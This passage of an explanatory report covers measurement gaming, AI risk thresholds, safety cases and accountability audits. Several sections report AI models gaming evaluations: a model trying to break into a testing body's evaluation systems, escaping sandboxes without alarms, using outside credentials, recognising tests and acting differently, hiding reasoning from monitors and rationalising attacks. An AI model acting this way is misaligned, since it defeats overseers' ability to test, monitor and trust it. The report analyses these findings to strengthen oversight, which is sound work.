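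Discounting works less well if the measure is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Suppose the true quality of 10,000 systems averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and recording errors add 100 points to the scores of ten systems. A buyer who takes the 1,000 highest scorers gets an average quality of about 67. A buyer who takes only the top ten gets the ten systems with faulty scores, whose average quality is about 50, no better than a random choice. If the companies that keep careless records also build worse systems, the top ten are worse than a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these outcomes the weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law, and prove that which one occurs depends on how common very large discrepancies are.

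A target can also push people outside the range in which the measure tracked the goal. If the regulator raises the target to 30%, staff must override 300 of 1,000 decisions when only 50 are wrong, so even reviewers who catch every error would have to overturn 250 correct decisions. This problem is harder to anticipate than noise, because past data come from offices that overrode 5% or less.

Random overriding works because careful checking leads to overrides, and the regulator has wrongly assumed that demanding overrides will therefore produce careful checking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language model training. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, a developer who rewards length may get longer answers that are no better.

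Deliberate manipulation is the hardest to prevent, since the manipulator can adapt to each fix. The office manager could ask the software's supplier to add 50 obvious mistakes a week for staff to correct. Every override would be justified, and nobody would need to look closely at the other decisions.

AI models can now manipulate a measure themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded this possibility in 2022 because the models in its experiments were not capable enough, and warned that its results might not hold once models were. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, accidentally gave a model a hacking task that was impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

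### When the target replaces the purpose

Staff who override the software at random know that they are only pretending to supervise it. In *The Score* (2026), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where people no longer see a difference between a measure and the goal it stands for. Climacus's *Avoiding Value Capture* applies the idea to institutions, describing how a proxy for success can become the definition of success unnoticed.

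Nguyen starts with his own experience of rock climbing, which he took up while overworked, according to SuperSummary's *The Score*. The routes' difficulty ratings motivated him at first, but he chased harder and harder routes until he stopped enjoying it, and a fellow climber urged him to savour the movement instead. In his profession, prestige rankings drew his attention away from the questions that had made him want to study philosophy.

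The same could happen at the benefits office without anyone cheating. In the first year, managers treat a 5% override rate as a rough sign that staff are paying attention. Some years later, the annual report describes a rate of 5.2% as "strong human oversight", promotions depend on the figure, and new employees have never heard any other reason for overriding. If an applicant then complains that staff never read her file, the office will tell her that oversight is above target.

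Value capture would explain why an institution keeps a metric after outsiders have shown that it fails. Better data do not help much if managers judge the data by the same metric. But the argument applies to any simplified goal, including verbal ones. For example, an office can come to believe that oversight means a human signature on every decision. Numbers probably make the problem worse because managers can use them to rank offices and set annual targets, though stories like Nguyen's can't show how often value capture happens or how much worse numbers make it.

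### Numbers as a restraint on officials

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter gives a political explanation for the appeal of numbers. He summarises quantitative objectivity as the use of rules "to confine and tame the personal and subjective". Officials who come under suspicion can no longer rely on their own judgement and need a calculation that outsiders can check. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which adopted increasingly uniform rules for calculating costs and benefits as power companies, railways and rival agencies attacked its choice of dams and other water projects.

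Nineteenth-century actuaries resisted rules of this kind. *book review trust in numbers* (2024) quotes a passage from Porter's book in which they told a select committee that "a sound company depends on judgment and discretion" and warned that uniform rules of calculation might produce "uniform errors". They had a point, because a mistake in a compulsory formula affects every company at once, but they were also defending their own discretion against people who wanted to check it.

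A delivery company that has promised "adequate human control" of its robots can decide later what "adequate" means. If a robot injures someone at night, the company can say that a supervisor asleep at home with a telephone was adequate. It may even say so honestly, since people who believe they did their best tend to read vague words in their own favour. If it had promised to stop its robots within two seconds in 99% of trials and missed that target, it would have to admit that it had failed or explain why the test was wrong. The danger is greatest when the company interprets the words itself. A court can be impartial, and its earlier decisions limit its later ones.

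Quantitative measures also leave some discretion, mostly over what to count. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an AISI experiment in which models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can access. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts. This figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Including them lowers the rate to 0.45 × 0.36, or about 16%. A critic of Anthropic would quote the 45% figure, and the company's press office would quote the 16%. Because AISI stated what it excluded, readers can calculate both rates, which they could not do from a verdict such as "hard to contain".

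Verbal criteria can also restrict discretion if their meaning is settled before the assessment. "The person on duty can stop any robot without asking permission" contains no number, but the case of the sleeping supervisor clearly fails it if somebody else was on duty and needed his approval. Porter does not want rules to replace judgement entirely. In an interview, Triple Canopy's *the greatest number*, he says that professional discretion can temper rules and give the spirit of a law some weight against its letter. Such discretion is safer when the person exercising it gains nothing from the exception.

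### Models that recognise a test

An AI model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models using 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models.

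A model's ability to recognise a test can distort the results in either direction. The model may behave well because it expects to be watched, or badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation matters. On a test of its capabilities, it may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presents evidence that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. It reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技.

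A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, but if it does, tests are much less likely to expose its failures. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, its chance of passing 100 tests without a failure would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If it suspected a test in 96 of the 100, only the other four could reveal anything, and that chance would rise to 0.95⁴, or 81%. An assessor would then need about 1,475 tests instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

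An assessor who reads the 100 transcripts has the same problem as one who counts failures. In 96 of them, the model thinks someone may be testing it, so good reasoning there is weak evidence of how it reasons when it doesn't suspect a test. Reading has the advantage that researchers can notice a model's suspicion when the model writes it down, but a model that expects readers may write with them in mind. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

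A transcript with no mention of testing does not prove that the model was unaware of being tested. Models need to write down less of their reasoning than they used to. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI had tested managed only problems that would take about six minutes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to leave its awareness of testing out of its written reasoning, and the model could still infer from a prompt that it was in a test.

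Even the reasons a model writes down may be poor evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 security incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A reader who accepted its justifications would excuse attacks that a simple count would include.

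Researchers are still uncertain how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, while in another, on models with public weights, such changes had small effects at most. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The explanation could be better training or greater awareness of the evaluation, since either would be expected to improve behaviour in the test.

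*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an Anthropic audit in which an investigator looked for this effect using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the audit linked Mythos 5.2's sense that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether these choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, and without that, nobody can correct the results.

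### What makes gaming harder

A second measure would expose the staff who override at random. If another reviewer checks each override, she will uphold about 80% of those by careful staff (40 of 50) and 5% of the random ones. Staff could respond by overriding only blatant mistakes, so the regulator would also need to know how many errors they miss. Campbell expected that combining imperfect indicators would reduce corruption, though he acknowledged that another researcher, Ridgway, doubted it. Combining indicators helps only if they have different weaknesses, which is not the case for ten safety scores that all come from tests the model can recognise.

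Withheld tests can measure how many errors staff miss. The regulator could add 20 wrong decisions to the week's cases without telling staff which they are. Careful staff would catch about 16 of them, and staff who override at random would catch about one. A qualitative assessor can do something similar by visiting the night shift unannounced. The method fails once people learn to recognise the planted cases, and cases used to test AI models have to be very realistic. Researchers have built coding tests that four models from 2025, including GPT-5, could not reliably distinguish from real work, but newer models may be harder to fool. Because the tests are secret, the office also can't object to a bad one until after the regulator has used it.

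Independent assessors have less reason to accept a flattering result. They can also decline to give a result, whereas a formula returns a score even when the evidence is poor. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found so much evaluation awareness that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need access to models' internals so that they can look for awareness a model does not express, and alter it to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

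Independence also depends on who controls publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit evaluator, was based only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Under such terms, however, the public sees only the reviews that a company did not veto.

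The regulator could also require staff to give a written reason for every override and let applicants challenge that reason. This suits qualitative criteria particularly well, because an applicant can argue that the reason doesn't fit her case, or that the office read the same words differently last month. Staff who override at random would have to invent 50 reasons a week. That used to be tedious, but a language model can now do it in seconds. The applicant is then the best check, since she knows the facts of her case and has a motive to dispute a false account of them. She has no such motive if the office wrongly approved her claim, so appeals will mostly uncover wrongful refusals.

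## Risk thresholds and safety cases for the most capable AI models

Before a company releases an AI model, it has to judge whether the model could help somebody attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, or could do serious damage by itself. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling such risks in the most capable ("frontier") models. Most frameworks rely on thresholds. If tests show that a model has crossed one, the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. Whether a model is released can therefore depend on what the words defining a threshold mean.

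### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Developers' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do instead. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, collected the thresholds for cyberattacks that developers had published by late 2025. These are typical:

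| Developer | The threshold is a model that... |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | gives "meaningful uplift" to a low- to medium-skilled person planning highly disruptive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Amazon | gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift" beyond other public tools |
| Meta | finds flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more |
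| Magic | makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws |

Uplift is the extra ability that someone gains from the model. Suppose that 10% of novices in a trial complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 15% do so with the model. Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether this uplift is "meaningful", because it amounts to only five more successes per hundred people but is also a 50% increase in the success rate.

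Numerical thresholds like Meta's and Magic's remove some of this ambiguity, but they measure capability rather than risk. The risk from a model that makes break-ins ten times cheaper also depends on how many attackers can get hold of it. OpenAI proposed a numerical threshold too, which a model would meet if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. It later removed the threshold, for reasons unknown to Jackson and her colleagues.

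They also object that many developers compare a new model with earlier models rather than with a world without AI. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 10%, and the developer never considers 10% "meaningful", the risk becomes 2.6 times as high without any model crossing the threshold. They want thresholds to be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one.

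*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which resulted from a 2026 workshop of 22 experts, similarly concludes that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right area of concern but lacks the quantitative definition that consistent enforcement needs. The report does not describe an experiment in which assessors applied the phrase and disagreed. The objection is plausible, given how differently people read words such as "likely", but nobody seems to have measured how much assessors disagree about "meaningful uplift".

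### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed evaluation of the frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), uses 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the paper's ideal framework, a developer first states its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses measurable indicators of danger, such as a test score, and pairs each with a measurable standard for its safeguards. If the developer can't meet the standard, it pauses.

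For each company and criterion, 780 pairs in all, they gave a percentage score, quoted the relevant passages, explained the score and suggested improvements. They then weighted the criteria to obtain totals. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The table compares the median company with an imaginary one that matches the best score on every criterion:

| Area | Median company | Best score on every criterion |
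|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues complain that thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, "quantitative or qualitative". So they do not object to qualitative thresholds as such. For example, the threshold "The model completes every stage of a simulated break-in without human help" specifies no quantity, but two testers could check it and would probably agree on whether a model met it.

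Much of the discretion companies keep has little to do with numbers. Companies write that they "may consider" pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", and often don't say who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company could replace "meaningful uplift" with "uplift of at least 20%" and still keep all of this discretion.

The evaluation is itself a weighted total of judgements, so a high governance score can make up for a missing risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective, and that they assess whether a commitment exists on paper, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The published quotations and reasons are more useful than the totals, because a reader who disputes a score can see the basis for it.

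The papers calling for numbers also have overlapping authors, so they represent fewer independent views than their count suggests. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes quantitative risk management, is an author of this evaluation, the workshop report and the risk model described below. Two researchers who led the workshop report were also main authors of the paper on cyber thresholds.

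### One step of a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on cyber thresholds, propose using Bayesian networks to replace a phrase like "meaningful uplift" with a probability. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities, which depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Their example models phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails, and its final variable is whether an employee opens one.

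The network is only an illustration, but they cite an experiment that can supply figures for one step. When AI researched the recipients and wrote the emails, 54% of recipients clicked on the link, against 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose experts guess that attackers now write 30% of their emails in this way. The chance that a recipient clicks is then

0.30 × 0.54 + 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.246.

If the experts had guessed 60%, the result would be 0.372. The experiment provides two of the three inputs, but the result still depends heavily on the guess. The network can also be used to calculate the probability of a cause from its effect. If somebody has clicked, the probability that AI wrote the email is 0.162/0.246, or 66% under the first guess.

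New data can correct the guess, but someone must first decide how much weight to give the guess. Jackson and her colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from an imaginary sample, whose size reflects the expert's confidence. Suppose the 30% counts as much as 20 emails, and investigators then examine 80 real phishing emails and find that AI wrote 48. The new estimate is (6 + 48)/100 = 54%. If the expert had been more confident, and the guess had counted as much as 320 emails, the same evidence would raise the estimate only to (96 + 48)/400 = 36%.

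### The price of a ransomware scenario

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine networks with actual numbers. One covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. They began with a world in which AI gives attackers no real help:

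| Factor | Best estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of this kind | 10 | An assumed 700 gangs and individuals, reduced by four successive fractions |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | A choice between estimates of 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.064 | The product of nine probabilities, one for each step |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | Surveys of ransoms and recovery costs |

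Multiplying the four gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

The second row shows how much a single number can depend on judgement. Murray and colleagues got 150 by estimating how many attacks ten people have time for, and 400 by assuming that a group needs about one ransom a month to stay motivated. Only the third estimate, 350, was based on past attacks. Records suggested three to four successful attacks a year, which they took to be the work of one person, so they multiplied by ten people and divided by an assumed success rate of 10%. They settled on 200, giving more weight to the estimate based on time.

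In their own model, however, the success rate is 6.4%. At that rate, the records imply about 550 attacks a year, more than the 500 they set as a plausible upper limit. Much of the evidence also counts successes per "affiliate", a customer of a ransomware service, who may be one person or a whole group. If the three to four successes belong to a whole group, the estimate falls to about 55 attacks a year. With everything else unchanged, the annual loss is $280 million with 550 attacks and $28 million with 55.

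Other factors rest on similarly weak evidence. Murray and colleagues found no direct data on how often the attacker's program succeeds in running on the victim's computer, so they assumed a 50% chance, with a plausible range of 20% to 90%. The estimated annual loss is $41 million at the low end of that range and $184 million at the high end.

Accounting for AI required estimates of how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task. Nine cybersecurity experts provided these for the ransomware scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, provided them for all nine scenarios. With the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' central 90% range for annual losses ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. The human experts expected larger increases than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as large. *A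 Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, attributes the gap to the language model's lower estimates of how much the ability to solve every puzzle in a hacking benchmark would help in a real attack.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue that publishing the numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree, which a verdict such as "moderate risk" does not. For example, experts could disagree about the weak assumption behind the figure of 350.

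### Harms without a record

Ransomware suits this method well because criminals have attacked thousands of companies, but the harms that worry developers most are rare or have never happened. Suppose that capable models have been available for three years and nobody has used one in a biological attack. If the chance of an attack is the same every year, three years without one are compatible, at the usual 5% level, with an annual probability as high as 63%, so the absence of attacks gives almost no reassurance.

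The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of nuclear accidents that had never occurred by combining the probabilities of smaller failures, such as a stuck valve. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues warn that this method requires engineers to know in advance how a system can fail. A reactor has a known set of valves, but nobody can list everything people might do with a general-purpose model.

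They also find problems with every source of data. Benchmarks indicate that a model has a capability, but not how likely anyone is to use it. Incident reports rarely record what AI contributed. Attacks without AI, which researchers need for comparison, will become harder to find as criminals adopt AI. Experts can fill the gaps, but they struggle to give informed estimates without data. Most risk models also treat their parameters as independent, although an attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the next. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be related in this way.

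Defenders of quantification can fairly answer that anyone who calls a risk "low" is also guessing, but without stating the guess, and that a range from $9 million to $1.7 billion shows how uncertain the estimate is. But anyone applying a threshold still has to decide whether the risk exceeds it. If society will tolerate losses of up to $500 million a year, the most likely figure in the ransomware scenario is well below the limit and the pessimistic one is more than three times the limit, so someone has to choose which figure to use. In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and her colleagues accept that defining "intolerable" risk is a task for society and that statistics can't settle it.

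The ratio of estimated risk with AI to estimated risk without it may be more trustworthy than either estimate alone. If Murray and colleagues have the number of criminal groups wrong by half, both estimates are wrong by half, but their ratio is unaffected. Other errors can still distort the ratio. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with late-2025 AI than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to cause friction and gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Cutting off the upper end of a range lowers its average, even if the actual risk is unchanged.

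### Safety cases

A developer can also argue that a model is safe without calculating a total risk, by making a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to them in their frameworks.

In a simple safety case, a developer might claim that a model can't help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer would support this with narrower claims: that the tests cover every skill such an attack needs, that the model fails them, that the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed, and that it wasn't failing on purpose. Test scores are direct evidence for the second claim only. The others need separate arguments, and a critic can dispute any of them. Besides arguing from inability, a developer can argue that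 its safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were capable of it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Reviewers can attach probabilities to some of these claims. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the four claims and they are independent, she should be about 66% confident that all of them are true (0.9⁴). Multiplying the probabilities exposes a weakness she might miss when reading four reassuring paragraphs in turn, though the 90% is again a judgement.

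The workshop report describes safety cases and quantitative risk models as complementary, with the models supplying some of the evidence for a safety case's argument. This seems more accurate than treating them as alternatives. A failure rate measured in tests strengthens a safety case, but the case also has to argue that the tests resemble real use.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare safety cases for frontier models with those in older industries. Their main objection is that AI researchers mostly propose to write safety cases after training, to justify a release. Engineers in older industries start a safety case when they begin to design a system, and they use it to find hazards, change the design and monitor the system until it goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made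 throughout its development, not because test aircraft haven't crashed.

They also find gaps in the reasoning. One published template goes from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Another proposal would turn safety arguments into fixed standards, which they think defeats the purpose of tailoring an argument to a particular system. They want AI developers to adopt the work that safety engineers do before making the argument: listing the hazards, deciding how much risk is acceptable, controlling and monitoring each hazard, and keeping records throughout. For example, if tests suggested that a model was learning to help with biological weapons, the developer could change the training data instead of waiting to see whether the finished model passes.

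Adopting safety cases doesn't guarantee safety. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what their writers already believe. A developer that writes its own safety case shortly before a planned launch has a strong incentive to produce this kind of document.

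### How regulators approve aircraft software

Aviation offers a precedent for accepting safety-critical software without measuring how often it fails. Under the usual guidance for airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone can't show that software meets this limit, because the software would have to run for over 340,000 years without a failure.

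Regulators instead accept DO-178C, a standard that ties the amount of work to the consequences of failure:

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives the developer must meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The objectives concern how the developer plans, writes, reviews and tests the software. At level A, testers must show that every condition in every decision can independently change the result. For a program that sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, they need one case in which both conditions are true, one in which only the height differs, and one in which only the wheel position differs. Testers can measure how much of the program they have covered this way, but the standard states that reaching a level does not imply any particular failure rate.

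IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, also treats hardware and software differently. It defines four integrity levels by target failure rates. At the highest level, a continuously operating safety function must average fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Engineers can use component failure records to calculate whether the hardware meets this target. For software, the standard mainly recommends stricter techniques at each higher level.

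This precedent shows that regulators can demand rigour without a risk estimate. An AI regulator could similarly sort models by the worst harm they might contribute to, and require more independent testing, security and monitoring at each higher level, without estimating how likely an attack is. The analogy is weaker for the testing itself, because DO-178C works by tracing each line of code to a written requirement, and the billions of numbers that produce a language model's behaviour are set in training and can't be individually traced in this way.

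The levels also depend on someone judging the consequences correctly. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after a flight-control function activated unintentionally. Boeing had earlier rated such activation as "major" in normal flight, two grades below catastrophic. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong, and more careful coding would not have corrected them.

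### What European and Californian rules ask for

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers, words or both. The Code's examples range from a rating such as "moderate" to a matrix with percentages and sums in euros. However, the tiers that developers use to decide whether a risk is acceptable must be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities. The Code also requires "state of the art" methods for modelling risk but, as the workshop report points out, does not define them.

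California's law on frontier models, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability, so a developer that estimates a one in 10,000 chance of such an incident can't tell from the definition whether the risk is "material".

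SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer choose the form of those thresholds. Jackson and her colleagues' paper on cyber thresholds overstates the law by describing it as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework therefore carries less risk of fines than a precise one. The law does require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons.

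A threshold also does little to constrain a developer if nothing has to happen when a model crosses it. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to a November 2026 report in The Next Web on a statement by the company's critics. Without those commitments, the company has more freedom to continue than it had before, however precisely it defines its thresholds.

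### From 3.1% to "low"

Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 included both a qualitative risk rating and a measured rate. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

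To decide whether a 3.1% rate is low, an assessor has to estimate how often the model will get a similar chance to leave the sandbox, how many of the resulting incidents a monitor would stop, and how many of the rest would do serious harm. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in a car's brakes. Suppose, for illustration, that people give the model a million long tasks. If one task in 10,000 offers such a chance, the model would take it about three times. If one in 100 does, the model would take it about 310 times. If the monitor stops none of these incidents and one in 100 does serious harm, the first case gives about a 3% chance of a serious incident and the second gives about three serious incidents.

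These estimates also assume that the model behaves in real use as it did in the test. Mythos 5.2 stated more often than other recent Claude models that it might be undergoing a test, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The comparison with Mythos 5 needs fewer assumptions. If the tests were the same and awareness of testing did not cause the improvement, a fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that the newer model is less prone to leaving its sandbox, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic could make that judgement easier to check by stating before the next test what rate would change its verdict from "low" to "moderate", and why.

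## Accountability and human oversight in audits and law

A hospital uses software that flags possible bleeding in the brain on CT scans. One night the software misses a bleed, the radiologist agrees with it, and the patient goes home and suffers brain damage. Her family want an explanation, and a court may have to decide whether the hospital is liable. The hospital's auditors need to know whether it could happen again, and a regulator has to decide whether the software can stay in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar hospital, without the accident, to illustrate how people can oversee AI.

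These people need different evidence. The auditors could use a figure for how often radiologists notice the software's mistakes, but the family could not learn from it why nobody noticed this one.

### The parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor has to answer to. People often call an organisation accountable just because they approve of its behaviour, and he wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether a particular official or agency is accountable. The table applies the parts of his definition to the hospital and adds features that an assessor could count.

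| Part | In the hospital | What an assessor could count |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The hospital, or the company that supplies the software | |
| Forum | A court, a regulator or the hospital's safety committee | |
| Duty to explain | The hospital must account for the missed bleed | Days until the family get an explanation, share of diagnoses logged |
| Questioning | The forum can demand records and challenge the answers | Share of requests for records that the hospital meets |
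| Judgement | The forum can find that the hospital acted wrongly | Share of complaints decided within a year |
| Consequences | Damages, a fine, dismissal or bad publicity | Size of the fines |

The counts are useful only if the parts of accountability exist. The hospital is not accountable if nobody can question its answers or act on them, even if it answers every complaint within two days. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information, although some scholars think that reporting, justification and debate are enough for accountability.

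Bovens counts even informal consequences, such as having to explain oneself on television, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still expose a failure, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. By this standard almost any hospital is accountable to somebody, so an arrangement can have every element of accountability without being good enough. Bovens treats its adequacy as a separate question, which he assesses from democratic, constitutional and learning perspectives. These assessments may differ because heavy fines, for example, may satisfy the public but discourage radiologists from reporting mistakes that their colleagues could learn from.

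Even the actor can be hard to identify. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, surveyed 54 people who work on AI. About a quarter thought that everyone involved in designing, developing or deploying a system should be responsible for its ethics, which would leave the family with nobody in particular to question. Only 13% gave the company's executives any of the responsibility. The researchers recruited participants through social media and mailing lists, so these percentages may not hold for the industry.

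### An audit built on documents and review

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an audit that a company carries out on its own product before launch. It has five stages, and the company that makes the hospital's software might go through them like this:

| Stage | What the auditors do | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Compare the intended use with the company's principles | A missed bleed can kill, so the stakes are high |
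| Mapping | Interview the people involved and list possible failures | The engineers assumed that a radiologist has ten minutes per scan |
| Artifact collection | Gather the documents that describe the data and the model | Few of the training scans came from elderly patients |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rate each risk | It often misses small bleeds in elderly patients |
| Reflection | Recommend changes, a delay or cancellation | Night staff have three minutes per scan, so the hospital needs a second reader |

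The auditors use numbers, such as the error rate for each group of patients, but Raji and colleagues warn against treating metrics as ends in themselves. They regard the choice between fewer false alarms and fewer missed cases as a question of values. They rate each risk only as high, mid or low. They also advise against yes-or-no questions, which can turn an audit into box-ticking, and prefer to ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk.

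This doesn't tell the engineers how large a difference between patient groups is acceptable. Raji and colleagues suggest that ethics could adopt thresholds like those in safety engineering, but they don't propose any. Without a threshold, managers who want to launch can dismiss the auditors' concerns as minor.

The article illustrates the process with two invented products. For a photo booth that detects smiles, the audit leads to modest changes, such as more varied training photographs and a smile detector that is off by default. For a tool that screens families for child abuse, the audit may lead the company to cancel the project. These examples explain the method well but provide no evidence that companies using it prevent more harm.

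Internal auditors can examine training data and company records that outsiders rarely see, and they can object before anyone is harmed. But they work for the company they audit, which Raji and colleagues acknowledge makes independence difficult. In Bovens's terms, they are a forum that can question and judge, but their managers control the consequences, and people affected by the system, such as a patient's family, cannot question the auditors.

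### The same hospital, scored by indicators

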